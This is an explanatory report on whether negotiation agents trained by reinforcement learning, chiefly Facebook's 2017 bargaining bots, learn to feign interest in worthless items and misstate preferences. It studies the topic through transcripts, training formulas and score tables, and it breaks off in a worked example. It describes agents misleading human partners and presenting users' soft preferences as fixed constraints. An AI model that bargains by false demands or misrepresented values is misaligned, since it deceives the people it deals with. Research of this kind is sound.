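# Feigned interest and misrepresented preferences in negotiation agents trained by reinforcement learning

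## The bargaining game and the claim about it

In 2017, researchers at Facebook's AI laboratory built programs that bargained in English over small sets of books, hats and balls. Each program's reward depended only on the points it got from the deal. The researchers reported that the programs sometimes demanded items worth nothing to them and later "compromised" by giving those items up.

Feigned interest is the tactic of acting as if one wants an item that has little or no value to oneself. Human negotiators used it long before 2017. Harvard's Program on Negotiation, in *Unethical Negotiation Tactics*, calls it the red herring and gives an example from 1989, when Sony was buying Columbia Pictures and wanted the producers Jon Peters and Peter Guber to run its new film division. They needed time to get out of a contract with Warner Brothers, so they raised two other issues that they did not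 care about. They argued over all three through the night and by morning had conceded the two false issues. In return, Sony gave them a month to negotiate with Warner.

The Facebook result was notable because nobody had taught the programs to feign interest. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) wrote that their agents had learned to deceive "without any explicit human design". Facebook's announcement was milder, listing the tactic under "intelligent maneuvers" and remarking that people use it regularly. A later survey, *AI Deception* (2023), made a stronger claim, describing a "deceptive plan" to feign interest first and pretend to compromise afterwards. A reader can find a demand and a later concession in a transcript much more easily than a plan.

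Researchers have continued to use the game with newer programs. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used it as one of seven negotiation games for eight recent language models, including two versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. They studied agents that bargain on a user's behalf, and the other games included negotiating the sale of a used car and an engineer's hourly rate. If rewarding an agent for good deals teaches it to feign interest, it could mislead the people it bargains with in deals like these.

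### Dividing the books, hats and balls

Two players see the same pool of five to seven items and must agree who gets what. Each player has a value function, a private list of how many points each item is worth to that player. A program "wants" a hat only in the sense that its value function gives the hat points. Neither player sees the other's list, so each has to infer it from the conversation. Feigned interest exploits the inference described in Facebook's announcement, that if you say you want the ball, you must value it highly.

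Lewis and colleagues drew the value functions at random under three constraints. The whole pool is worth 10 points to each player, every item is worth something to at least one of them, and some items are worth something to both. The players therefore cannot both score 10. The second constraint matters for feigned interest because an item that is worthless to one player is always worth something to the other. A player who demands a worthless item is therefore threatening the other player with a loss, and can later give that player a gain by conceding it.

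If the players fail to agree, each receives the no-deal payoff, which is zero in this game. They also score zero if they record different deals after they finish talking.

The slides for a talk on *Deal or No Deal?* by Lewis, Yarats and colleagues include an example of dividing items that is small enough to work through by hand. The players are called Ann and Ben here.

| Item | Number in the pool | Points to Ann, each | Points to Ben, each |
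|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Hat | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Ball | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Suppose they share out the objects as evenly as they can, without talking about what they like. Ann takes a book, a hat and the ball, and Ben takes a book and two hats. She scores 4 and he scores 3. If Ann instead takes all three hats and Ben takes the books and the ball, she scores 9 and he scores 7. Both more than double their scores without being generous, because each gives up things that matter more to the other. Negotiation researchers call this kind of trade logrolling.

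The 9–7 deal is Pareto-optimal, which means that no other division would improve one player's score without lowering the other's. If Ann gives Ben one of her hats, the scores become 6 and 8, and that deal is Pareto-optimal too. Pareto-optimality rules out waste but doesn't determine who gets the larger share, so Ann and Ben can agree that he should have the books and the ball and still disagree about who gets the third hat.

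### Why each side has something to hide

A concession is a move in which a negotiator settles for less than it asked for before. The negotiator usually gives up something it values, which is why the other side may feel obliged to concede something in return.

Now suppose Ben opens by offering Ann two hats and keeping the rest, the 6–8 deal. An honest Ann replies that the books are worthless to her and that she would like the third hat. Ben may well agree, but she has given him no particular reason to, since the books are already in his share. Suppose instead that she demands all the hats and both books, which would leave Ben with only the ball, worth 5 points. When she then "gives up" the books in exchange for the third hat, Ben's score rises to 7 and he seems to have won something. Ann gets 3 points more than in Ben's opening offer, and the books she conceded were worth nothing to her.

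Every Pareto-optimal deal in this example gives Ben both books, because each book left with Ann wastes a point. Feigning interest in the books lets Ann demand something in return for them, even though Ben would get them in any efficient deal. She could also have reached the final 9–7 division by negotiating honestly, so we can't tell from the deal alone whether she feigned interest.

The tactic can also go wrong. Ben might believe Ann, let her keep the books, and claim the ball and a hat for himself. Each would then score 6, and two points would be wasted. Or he might lose patience and leave, and both would get zero.

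*The Misrepresentation Game* (Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, 2016) analyzes how to lie profitably in a negotiation while seeming fair. It describes the underlying dilemma negotiators face. Those who reveal their preferences make themselves easy to exploit, yet negotiators need honest information from each other to find the efficient deals. A common solution is reciprocity, where each side shares information about what it wants in return for comparable information from the other, but this works only while both tell the truth.

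In the paper's example, a man and a woman divide three apples and three oranges. The man values every fruit at $5. The woman values apples at $10 each and does not want the oranges. If both are honest, the fair split gives her two apples and him the remaining apple and the oranges, so each gets $20 worth of fruit. If she says that she likes all the fruit equally, he will think it fair for her to take the three apples and for him to take the three oranges. She then gets $30 worth and he gets $15 worth, but he believes that they split the basket evenly. Besides winning her a contested item, the lie changes his idea of what a fair deal would be.

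### Four things a negotiator can do with private information

Writers on human and automated negotiation often use the word "misrepresentation" for several kinds of conduct. Four of these need to be distinguished, because evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

A negotiator can *withhold a value*, as a language model did in one scenario from *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025). The model was trained with points in the same game as its reward. The pool held three books, a hat and two balls, and the hat was worth nothing to the agent. Before training, the agent told its partner so and offered the hat in exchange for the books and balls, but the two got confused over the arithmetic and never closed a deal. After training, it asked what the partner wanted, didn't reveal its own value for the hat, and proposed a split that gave each side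 8 points. It never pretended to want the hat, which would have been a different tactic. Across the conversations that Jiang and colleagues compared, the share in which the agent revealed item values fell from 71.3% to 57.0%.

A negotiator can *state a false value*. In an example from *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), two countries bargained over a shared river, and the researchers instructed the model playing one of them to be deceptive. Irrigation was worth 5 points to that country and hydropower 1. The model told the other side that its farmers were coping well and that it really needed steady hydropower.

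A negotiator can *demand what it does not want*. This is the simplest form of feigned interest, and it requires no false statement. "I'll take the hats and the books" is a proposal that Ann could defend as an opening position, but Ben will probably infer something false from it about what she wants. In practice, the demand and a false statement often occur together. The woman with the fruit basket lied about oranges so that she could trade them away, and the country on the river exaggerated the importance of an issue worth only a tenth of its total. These are also feigned interest, since both parties acted as if they wanted something that had little or no value to them.

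Finally, a negotiator can *overstate a limit on price*. This limit is the reservation price, the worst price that a buyer or seller would still accept. In an example from *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), the buyer can get a bag of rice elsewhere for $2 and the seller can sell it elsewhere for $1, so any price in between suits both. A seller who claims that she cannot go below $1.80 is overstating her limit. Pan and colleagues tracked a closely related behavior they call preference hardening, in which an agent presents its user's soft preference to the other side as a fixed constraint.

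Preference misrepresentation is any message or offer that suggests false values or limits. It includes false statements of value, demands for things the negotiator does not want, and inflated limits. Silence alone suggests nothing false, although it can help a false belief persist. Cramton and Dees (1993), in *Promoting Honesty in Negotiation*, count concealment as deceptive only when the negotiator intends it to create or support a false belief. Miceli-Barone and colleagues make a similar distinction in their honesty score, which a judge model assigns on a scale from 0 to 4. Outright lies score 0, misleading but technically true claims score 1, and withholding scores 2, the neutral midpoint.

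That score concerns what a negotiator says about its own price limit, so it is limited as evidence about feigned interest. Feigned interest needs at least two issues, because the agent has to demand something it doesn't value and then concede it. A buyer and a seller who haggle only over the price of a bag of rice have no such item to trade away. An agent that learns to lie about its price floor has learned a related form of deception, but it may or may not go on to demand books it has no use for.

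### How a program learns to bargain

The Facebook agents began as an imitation model, trained only to predict what human negotiators said and what deals they agreed to. Such a model produces fluent messages but is not trained to get a good deal. It tends to accept poor offers because people very often say they agree.

In reinforcement learning, the agent plays through a whole negotiation and receives a task reward, the score that training is meant to raise. Here, the reward is the agent's points from the deal. Training then makes the words the agent chose more likely in future if the reward was above its recent average, and less likely if it was below. The reward does not depend on whether the messages were true.

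The agent usually practices against another program. In self-play, that program is a copy or near-copy of the agent. Lewis and colleagues used the imitation model as the partner and kept it fixed, because the conversations drifted away from human language when both sides learned.

A second method works during the conversation, without changing the model's training. Before sending a message, the agent simulates different ways the rest of the conversation might go, called rollouts. In an example from the slides, the partner has offered the agent one book and wants to keep the rest. If the agent thanks the partner and accepts, both simulated conversations end with 2 points. If it refuses and says that it needs all three hats, one simulated partner gives in, for 9 points, and another offers two hats, for 6. The average is 7.5, so the agent refuses. However, the rollouts are only useful if the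 simulated partner is realistic, and a real person may be less willing to concede.

### What the evidence has to settle

A transcript in which an agent demands a worthless item and later gives it up does not show that reinforcement learning produced the tactic. The agent could have asked for the item by mistake. It could also have picked up the tactic from the human dialogues used to train the imitation model, if people use it as regularly as Facebook's announcement claims. To attribute the tactic to the reward, one would want to know how often agents use it before and after reinforcement learning, and with and without rollouts.

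A high score in one negotiation is weak evidence that the false demand helped, since Ann could have reached 9 points honestly. A more useful test compares negotiators who have the same values but differ in whether they make the false demand. The comparison has to include negotiations that end without a deal, because each of those scores zero. It also has to specify the partner, since a tactic that works on an imitation model may only annoy a person.

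Whether the agent deceives depends on what its partner comes to believe and, on definitions like that of Cramton and Dees, on what the agent intended. Intention is hard to identify in a program trained to score points, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues ask readers to treat their use of words such as "lying" and "honesty" for language models as metaphorical.

The evidence comes from the 2017 transcripts and scores, laboratory studies of people, agents that choose a bargaining move before its wording, language models trained on bargaining profit, and attempts to measure how far a partner's beliefs move from the truth.

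## The 2017 Facebook experiment and its transcripts

Lewis and colleagues published an example of feigned interest by an agent that had learned from human dialogues and from reinforcement learning, and that also used rollouts. This combination of methods makes it hard to say where the behavior came from.

### Learning from people

The players were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, who bargained with each other in a chat window. They produced 5,808 dialogues covering 2,236 scenarios, each consisting of a pool of items and the two players' values for them. The dialogues averaged 6.6 turns and fewer than eight words per turn. Players agreed on a deal 80.1% of the time and scored 6.0 points on average. A pair that hadn't settled after ten turns could give up.

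Workers earned 15 cents per dialogue, plus 5 cents if they got the maximum score. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), who used the same game to train language models in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, found that this kind of pay encouraged workers to end games quickly, because rushing through many games earned more than trying for a high score. They paid their own workers for every point instead. The pay may therefore explain some of the readiness to agree in the 2017 dialogues, and a program that imitates the dialogues will learn that readiness too.

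The imitation model was a recurrent neural network, a program that reads text one word at a time and updates a summary of what it has read. It was tiny compared with current language models. Its input was six numbers: the count of each item and its value to the player. From these it learned to predict the whole conversation, including the other player's words, and a separate component learned to predict the final deal from the finished conversation. In conversations between two copies of the imitation model, 76% of the messages appeared word for word in the human dialogues. An agent that asks for "everything else" may therefore be repeating a sentence from a worker who did want everything else.

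### Learning from points

For reinforcement learning, Lewis and colleagues took a copy of the imitation model, agent A, and had it bargain with the original, agent B. Only A changed. After each conversation, training adjusted the probability of each word that A had written according to this quantity:

R(xₜ) = γ^(T − t) × (r^A(o) − μ)

- xₜ is the word that A wrote at position t in the conversation.
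- T is the length of the conversation, so T − t is the number of words still to come.
- o is the deal, and r^A(o) is the number of points A gets from it.
- μ is the running average of the scores so far.
- γ is the discount factor, set at 0.95, which gives more weight to words near the end.

Lewis and colleagues write the formula as a sum over all of A's words, and the line above is the term for one word.

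Suppose the average so far is 6 and A gets a deal worth 10. The difference is 4, and the last word of the conversation gets the full 4. A word 27 places before the end gets 4 × 0.95²⁷, or about 1. If the talks end without a deal, the difference is −6, and training makes all of A's words less likely. The formula doesn't single out the words that earned the points. If A opens with a pointless demand and then closes an excellent deal for some unrelated reason, training reinforces the demand along with A's other words.

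Keeping agent B fixed limited the drift away from human language. This drift could be severe, and slides for the talk by Lewis and colleagues show agents stuck repeating "to me to me to me". As a second precaution, the researchers made one update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates, which pulled A's wording back toward what people write. Training covered 4,086 simulated conversations.

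### Choosing a message with rollouts

Before each message, an agent with rollouts compares 10 candidate messages by simulating the rest of the conversation five times for each. The network learned to predict both players, so the agent can write the partner's lines as well as its own. It multiplies the points from each simulated deal by the deal's estimated probability given the conversation, because the two players might record different deals. It then sends the candidate with the highest average score.

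The agent therefore runs 50 simulated conversations to choose each message, but only five for each candidate. When two candidates are about equally good, the choice between them is largely luck. An honest demand and an inflated one could easily be this close if they lead to the same deal.

Lewis and colleagues expected rollouts to bring out deception. They reasoned that the imitation model would give a deceptive message a low probability, since the people in the data were "generally honest", but that the message might still earn a high score. An agent that picks messages by simulated points might send it, even though one that picks by probability rarely would. Rollouts could therefore plausibly lead to feigned interest without reinforcement learning.

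### Better deals, but fewer of them

The researchers tested four agents on scenarios held out of training. Each agent bargained with the imitation model and with Mechanical Turk workers. The researchers told the workers that their partners were human, and few workers seem to have realized otherwise. The scores below are averages out of 10 that count a failed deal as zero.

| Agent | Its score against the imitation model | Deals agreed | Its score against people | People's score | Deals agreed |
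|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts only | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

Against the imitation model, the agent with both methods was by far the strongest. It earned 8.3 points to its partner's 4.2 and almost always got a deal. Against people it earned 4.6 points, slightly less than the plain imitation model's 4.7. It averaged 8.0 points when it got a deal with a person, compared with the imitation model's 6.2, but this gain was cancelled out because only 57.2% of its conversations ended in a deal, compared with 76.5% for the imitation model.

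Facebook described this more favorably in its announcement, saying that the best agent's performance "matched that of human negotiators". That is fair as a comparison with the people the agent negotiated against, who got 4.2 points, but people had earned 5.8 points against the imitation model. The agent with both methods came out ahead of its partners because they earned so much less, not because it earned more itself.

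Reinforcement learning without rollouts lowered the agent's score against people from 4.7 to 4.3. But it raised the score of a similar word-by-word agent in a follow-up by two of the same researchers, *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (Yarats and Lewis, 2017). Against people, that agent averaged 5.30 points after imitation alone, 6.01 with reinforcement learning and 6.99 with rollouts, while people bargaining with each other averaged 6.64. Yarats and Lewis didn't report agreement rates next to these scores, so we can't tell whether the newer agents drove fewer people away or just got better deals from those who stayed. In both papers, rollouts helped more than reinforcement learning did.

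Lewis and colleagues attribute most of the failed deals to aggressive bargaining. The agent that used both methods took 7.2 turns per conversation with people, compared with 5.3 for the imitation model, and it tended to rephrase the same demand. The imitation model, its simulated partner in training, often gives in to this, but people often preferred zero points to giving in, and training had not prepared the agent for that. In one conversation from the talk slides, the agent wrote "I will take the balls and hat" four times, while its partner asked whether it was reading the replies and then declared no deal.

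These scores don't isolate the effect of feigned interest, though some readers take them as evidence that deception works. An agent that just repeats itself until its partner gives up would also do very well against the imitation model and badly against people.

### Four books, two hats and a ball

Lewis and colleagues illustrate feigned interest with a conversation between a person and the agent that used both methods. The items and values were as follows.

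| Item | Number in the pool | Points to the agent, each | Points to the person, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Hat | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Ball | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The agent opened by offering the person the ball if it could have everything else. The person refused, saying the ball was "not going to give me anything". The agent then wrote that it needed the hats and that the person could have the rest, and the person accepted. The agent scored the maximum of 10 points, and the person scored 6.

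The agent's opening proposal would also have given it 10 points but left the person with 2. Dropping the books therefore raised the person's score by 4 points without lowering the agent's. This would have looked like a substantial concession to the person, who couldn't see the agent's values, because the agent had asked for six items and settled for two.

The natural alternative was for each player to take one hat and for the person to get everything else. The agent would then have scored 5 and the person 8. Both that split and the actual deal are Pareto-optimal, so the two players' interests conflicted over the second hat. The agent got that hat, and giving up the books may have helped. If the person had known that the books were worthless to the agent, they might have seen that it had given up nothing, and might have held out for a hat.

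But honest bargaining could have produced the same deal. The agent's second message honestly asked for exactly the items the agent valued and offered the rest. If the agent had opened with that message, the person might well have accepted at once, because 6 points was as much as people averaged when they bargained with each other. The person might instead have asked for a hat. We can't determine which from one conversation, and Lewis and colleagues did not run the same scenario with an honest opening.

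The person's remark about the ball is also odd, because the ball was worth 2 points to them, so the remark was literally false. They may have meant that 2 points out of 10 was next to nothing, or they may have misread the values on the screen. They may also have been understating the ball's value to get a better offer, which would mean the human misrepresented their preferences. On that interpretation, the person made the false statement about value in the best-known example of a deceptive bargaining agent. The agent made no explicit claim about what the books were worth to it. Whether its opening demand was still deceptive depends on the definition of deception, which a later section covers.

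The slides for the talk include another example, under a heading that calls the models "apparently deliberately deceptive". A single item was worth all 10 points to the agent, which asked for that item and some hats that were worth nothing to it. This example fits feigned interest less neatly, because the split proposed in the last message shown would leave the agent with at least one hat. The hats must have been worth something to the partner, so that split would waste points. An agent using the hats as bargaining chips should have traded them all away.

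### The missing rates

Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" of feigned interest. They don't say how many cases they found or how many conversations they looked through, so we don't know how often the agent feigned interest when it could have.

The researchers also don't report how often the other agents used this tactic. Comparing the four agents in the table of scores would have helped show where the behavior came from. If it appeared only in the agents that used rollouts, for example, the word "learned" would be somewhat misleading, since rollouts leave the network unchanged. The researchers had conversations from all four agents, but they published one example of this tactic, from the agent that combined training and rollouts.

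The paper and Facebook's announcement also don't report how often people used the tactic. The paper describes the people in the data as generally honest, while the announcement treats the tactic as common. Both descriptions could be true if people rarely make false statements but often ask for more than they want. In that case, the imitation model's training data would have contained many inflated demands, and the announcement's claim that the bot "discovered" the tactic would be doubtful.

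These rates would not be hard to estimate. Because the values are known, one could take every scenario in which an item is worthless to a player and count how often that player's first proposal asks for the item and how often the player later gives it up. The same count would work for the 5,808 human dialogues, which Facebook released with the code.

Later writers have sometimes assumed that such a figure exists. Liao and colleagues cite the 2017 paper as having found that self-play "increased the rate of lying and deceptive behavior", although it contains no such rate. They contrast this with their own experiment, in which they had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, play the game against itself and repeatedly trained it on the conversations that scored above average. During training, the share of inconsistent messages and proposals fell from 27% to 6%. These included lies about an item's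 value, but also proposals that involved nonexistent items or contradicted what the players had just agreed.

Much of that decline probably came from the model making fewer basic errors. Before training, GPT-3.5 reached a valid deal with itself in only 6.8% of games, and it often invented items or changed its own item values partway through. The measure could also miss feigned interest altogether, since an agent can demand books that are worthless to it without saying anything false about their value. The result shows that training on points in this game doesn't always make a model's messages less accurate, but it doesn't show whether the 2017 agents feigned interest more after training than before.

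The 2017 agents also used another misleading tactic. They sometimes started a message as if they were accepting an offer and then proposed something else, which frustrated their human partners. In an example from Yarats and Lewis, one side offers two hats and the other replies "Okay deal, so I get 3 hats". Yarats and Lewis found this only in models that used rollouts, which is some evidence for separating the effect of rollouts from that of training.

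Lewis and colleagues suggest that false agreement scores well in simulation because of a statistical pattern in how people end conversations. In the human dialogues, messages that begin with "I agree" usually come at the end, and the other person rarely keeps bargaining after them. A network that has learned this pattern will predict, after such a message, that its partner is about to accept. The agent does not need to model what its partner will believe. Feigned interest could have a similar origin, but nobody has published the corresponding comparison for it.

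### Asking for everything and dropping the cheapest items

A much simpler rule would also produce the conversation about the books and hats. The rule is to ask for nearly everything and, if the other side refuses, to drop whatever is worth least. An agent that follows it will often demand worthless items and concede them later, even if it didn't intend to concede them when it made the demand.

This differs a lot from the plan that *AI Deception* attributes to the agent. Lewis and colleagues describe deceit as a complex skill that requires forming hypotheses about the other agent's beliefs and that children learn relatively late. An agent can ask for a lot and then concede at little loss to itself without a plan or any representation of beliefs.

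Another of their transcripts fits the simple rule well. There were three books, three hats and a ball, and the agent valued each hat at 2 points and each book and the ball at 1 point. It asked for all the books and hats. The person insisted on the books and something else, and the agent offered one book and the ball. The agent ended up with the hats and the ball, for 7 points, while the person took the books, for 6. The agent had again asked for nearly everything and then given up low-value items while keeping the hats. This would not count as feigned interest, since the books were worth 3 points to the agent in total, but the pattern is the same as in the famous example, where the low-value items happened to be worth zero.

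One would also expect a negotiator using the tactic deliberately to ask for something in return for the false issues, as the producers in the Sony negotiation did when they gave up theirs for a month's time. In the famous example, the agent gave up the books but asked only for the two hats, which it had already demanded in its opening message. Giving up the books may have made its retreat look generous, but the agent never explicitly traded them.

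A third transcript fits neither account. The same agent faced a pool of one book, one hat and three balls, with the balls worth nothing to it. In its first message, it offered all three balls and asked for the book and the hat. If it had a habit of feigning interest or of asking for everything, it would have asked for at least some of the balls. The person wanted the book, but the agent held out and got its full 10 points, leaving the person with 6. The scores were the same as in the example of feigned interest, although this time the agent had asked only for what it valued.

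The follow-up by Yarats and Lewis contains an even franker conversation. Four balls were worth nothing to an agent that used rollouts, and it told its partner that "the balls are worthless" and that it needed the hat and the book. It eventually gave up the hat, worth 1 point, and kept the book, worth 9.

These agents sometimes demanded worthless items and sometimes gave them away immediately. This would be expected of programs that generate a few messages resembling human ones and then choose among them using noisy estimates of points. It is also compatible with an agent that feigns interest only when it expects to gain from it. To tell these explanations apart, one could raise an item's worth to the agent from zero to 1 point and leave the rest of the scenario unchanged. An agent that just gives up its least valuable items should behave almost exactly as before. If the agent uses worthless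 items as bargaining chips, it should ask for the item more often when it is worth zero than the points alone would explain, and should try to get something in return for it.

A person who takes the agent's opening demand at face value forms the same false idea of what the agent values, whether the agent planned the deception or followed a simple rule. But if it followed a simple rule, the 2017 experiment demonstrated that reinforcement learning and rollouts made an agent greedier, with false signals of interest as a side effect.

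### Training against a partner that refuses

In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) retrained agents of this kind on the same human dialogues, using code based on Facebook's, to find out why people walked away from the agents. They concluded that the standard procedure was "fundamentally flawed" because it failed to teach the value of compromise.

They traced the problem to the training partner. About 80% of the human dialogues end in a deal, so a model that imitates them will agree to almost anything. In one example, a hat was worth 7 of the imitation model's 10 points, but the model let the other agent have it and accepted a deal worth zero. An agent trained with such a partner seldom learns that pushing too hard can lose the deal. When two of these agents bargained with each other, they restated their demands until they ran out of turns.

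Chawla and colleagues tried two remedies, changing the agent's reward and changing its training partner. The reward was either selfish (the agent's own points) or fair (its own points minus three quarters of the gap between the two scores). The partner was either the imitation model or an agent already trained on the selfish or the fair reward. They trained one agent for each of the six combinations. Each agent trained on nearly 16,000 simulated conversations and then bargained with about 100 people. If a conversation reached 20 messages without a deal, it counted as a failure and both sides got zero points. The agent with the selfish reward and the imitation model as its partner was trained using the standard 2017 procedure without rollouts.

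| Agent's reward | Training partner | Agent's score | Person's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitation model | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.4% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% |
| Fair | Imitation model | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.0% |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.2% |

The selfish and fair agents' own scores did not differ significantly. As in the 2017 experiment, but to a lesser degree, the selfish agents earned more than the fair ones when they reached a deal (6.79 points compared with 6.28) but lost that advantage through failed negotiations.

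The differences for the human partners were larger. People who faced the standard agent scored 4.70 on average, and almost a fifth of the conversations ended without a deal. When the agent had trained against another selfish agent, people scored 6.18 and the failure rate was half as high. Both agents were trained with the same reward, which ignored the partner's points. Chawla and colleagues attribute the improvement to training against a stubborn partner that doesn't give in. The agent scores zero whenever it refuses to compromise with such a partner, so it learns to make concessions to get a deal.

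The newer study's failure rates aren't directly comparable with those from 2017. In nearly 30% of its cases, the person and the agent recorded different deals, mostly by mistake, and the researchers corrected these by hand where the intended deal was clear. In the 2017 experiment, a deal counted as agreed only if both sides recorded the same one. Some of the failures may therefore have resulted from clerical errors rather than people losing patience, although Lewis and colleagues attribute most of them to the agents' tactics.

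Chawla and colleagues studied whether agents learn to give up things they value, and found that the standard agent is poor at this. They did not measure feigned interest, but their finding is relevant to the 2017 transcript, in which the "compromise" over the books did not require the agent to give up anything it valued.

The paper's sample conversations with people also include several demands for worthless items, which turned out very differently. In one, the standard agent valued books at 3 points, hats at 2 and the three balls at 0. It began with an honest request for the books and hats. The person wanted the books and offered the rest. The agent then asked for the books and balls, which would have left the person with only the hats. These were worth nothing to the person, who walked away. The agent gained nothing by asking for the balls and gave up hats it valued, so the request looks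 more like a mistake than a bluff.

In another conversation, an agent with the fair reward asked for a ball, worth 7 points to it, and two books, worth nothing to it. The person agreed and took the hats. The agent scored 7 and the person 6, but the person would have scored 10 with the books as well. The fair reward penalizes any gap between the scores, so the agent's reward is 6.25 for the 7–6 deal and would be only 4.75 for a 7–10 deal that gave the person the books. An agent with this reward can therefore have a real reason to keep an item that is worth no points to it.

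The transcript that most resembles successful feigned interest comes from the agent with the selfish reward and the selfish training partner. The agent valued the four hats at 2 points each, the two balls at 1 point each, and the one book at 0. It asked for the hats and balls, and the person offered only the hats. The agent then demanded the hats and the book, which was worth 4 points to the person. The person refused at first but soon added a ball to the offer. The agent dropped its demand for the book and finished with 9 points instead of the 8 from the hats alone. The person gave up 3 points by adding the ball.

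The demand for the book worked if it was a tactic, but the agent's response to a later offer makes it difficult to read the demand as part of a plan. When the person offered all the hats and one ball, the agent said it couldn't do that, then said it needed the hats and at least one ball, which was what it had just been offered.

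## Why a reward for points alone can favour false signals of interest

The training rule that Lewis and colleagues used would favor false demands if the 2017 agent made them at least occasionally during training and if conversations with such demands earned more points, on average, than its other conversations. The agent would not need the plan that *AI Deception* attributes to it.

### How a pointless demand earns credit

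An agent gets one score for a whole conversation, and the score doesn't show which of its words helped. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. The 2017 rule handled it crudely, by making all of the agent's words more likely or less likely together.

In a single conversation this often rewards the wrong words, but over many conversations the mistakes tend to cancel out. Suppose an agent opens half its conversations with an honest request and the other half with a demand that includes a worthless item. The honest openings lead to 6.8 points on average and the false ones to 7.2, so the overall average is 7. A single conversation can score anywhere from 0 to 10, so training will sometimes strengthen the honest opening and sometimes the false one. Over many conversations, though, the false opening scores 0.2 points above the overall average, and the agent learns to use it more. As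 it does, the overall average climbs toward 7.2 and the honest opening falls further below it.

The reward ignores whether messages are true, so it would favor neither a truthful opening nor a false one if both earned 7 points. If the false demand earned even slightly more, the reward would favor it.

Two features of the 2017 training would have made feigned interest harder to learn. The first was the discount factor, which gave later words more credit. An agent has to demand an item before it can concede it, so the demand always gets less credit than the concession. The second was that the training was short. If one in twenty of the 4,086 practice conversations had included the tactic, the agent would have had about 200 examples to learn from, and the large variation in scores could easily hide an advantage of a few tenths of a point.

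Rollouts largely avoid the credit assignment problem. The agent compares several messages at the same point in the same conversation, so a difference in their simulated scores comes from the messages or from chance, not from something the agent said earlier. This is another reason to suspect that rollouts contributed to the famous transcript. But both methods depend on how the partner responds to a false demand, and in both the partner was a model.

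### A partner that takes demands at face value

The practice partner learned to negotiate from people who, according to Lewis and colleagues, were generally honest. If people who asked for books usually valued them, their partners had good reason to treat the request as sincere and to treat giving up the books as a concession. A model trained to predict these conversations will respond the same way, without needing any notion of sincerity, because it continues the conversation as people did when the other side meant what it said.

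This partner also never learned to discount false demands, as a person would start to do after repeatedly meeting the same trick. Its network stayed fixed throughout training, which kept the agents' language readable but meant that it responded to the last false demand just as it would have responded to the first.

However, feigning interest doesn't help against a partner that is too accommodating. If the partner agrees to everything, an agent that wants hats can simply ask for them, and one that demands worthless books will end up with them. The tactic works best on a partner that resists at first and then answers a concession with one of its own. The 2017 imitation model often gave in when an agent repeated itself, so practicing with it may have taught agents to be stubborn more than to feign interest.

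Chang (2020), in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that the partner strongly affects what agents learn, even when they exchange only offers, not messages. His agents learned to exploit opponents whose demands fell on a fixed schedule. They learned to cooperate with some opponents that adjusted their offers in response to the agent's own, and those deals were fairer.

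### Points selected among human-like messages

The reward did not produce the tactic entirely on its own. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen messages that the agent produces, and the 2017 agent began as a copy of the imitation model. Lewis and colleagues also made the agent's choice of words more conservative by doubling the model's internal scores for each word before sampling, which squares the probabilities and rescales them. If a word has a 10% chance and its only alternative has 90%, the first word's chance falls to about 1%. The agent therefore rarely produced unusual messages, which left few opportunities to reward them. The candidates for rollouts came from the same model.

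One of the paper's measurements roughly shows how far the agents moved from human habits. The researchers took 2,083 distinct messages that people had written and checked how highly each agent ranked the message a person had actually sent at a given point. The average rank was 522 for the imitation model and almost unchanged, at 518, after reinforcement learning. It was 844 with rollouts and 860 with both methods, so the agents with rollouts chose quite differently from people.

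Still, an agent can mislead its partner with ordinary sentences. It could have learned to ask for "everything else" from the human dialogues, and training for points could have led it to do so in a situation where an honest person rarely would.

Agents can also learn to ask for too much without any human examples. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of agents from scratch to divide peppers, cherries and strawberries. Both agents kept learning, and each could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. When the agents cared only about their own points, they typically first asked for more than they ended up getting. On a scale where 1 is the most an agent could get, the first agent's final reward was 0.24 below the value of its opening proposal, and the second agent's was 0.18 below.

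In the paper's example, a strawberry was worth 1 point to the first agent, a cherry 7 and a pepper 8. The agent asked for four strawberries and some of the peppers and cherries, then dropped the strawberries from its next proposal and kept the rest the same. This resembles a simple rule of asking for a lot and then dropping whatever is worth least. It is hard to see as a bluff, because the pool contained only one strawberry and both agents would have scored zero if the partner had accepted the first proposal.

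### One book and five hats

Whether a false demand earns an agent more points also depends on what its partner considers a fair deal. Suppose two negotiators, A and B, have to divide one book and five hats. The book is worth nothing to A and 5 points to B, while each hat is worth 2 points to A and 1 point to B. The whole pool is therefore worth 10 points to each, and neither gets anything without a deal.

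Any efficient division gives B the book. These are the three most balanced ones:

| Hats for A | Hats for B, with the book | A's points | B's points | Lower of the two scores | Product of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 42 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 48 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 50 |

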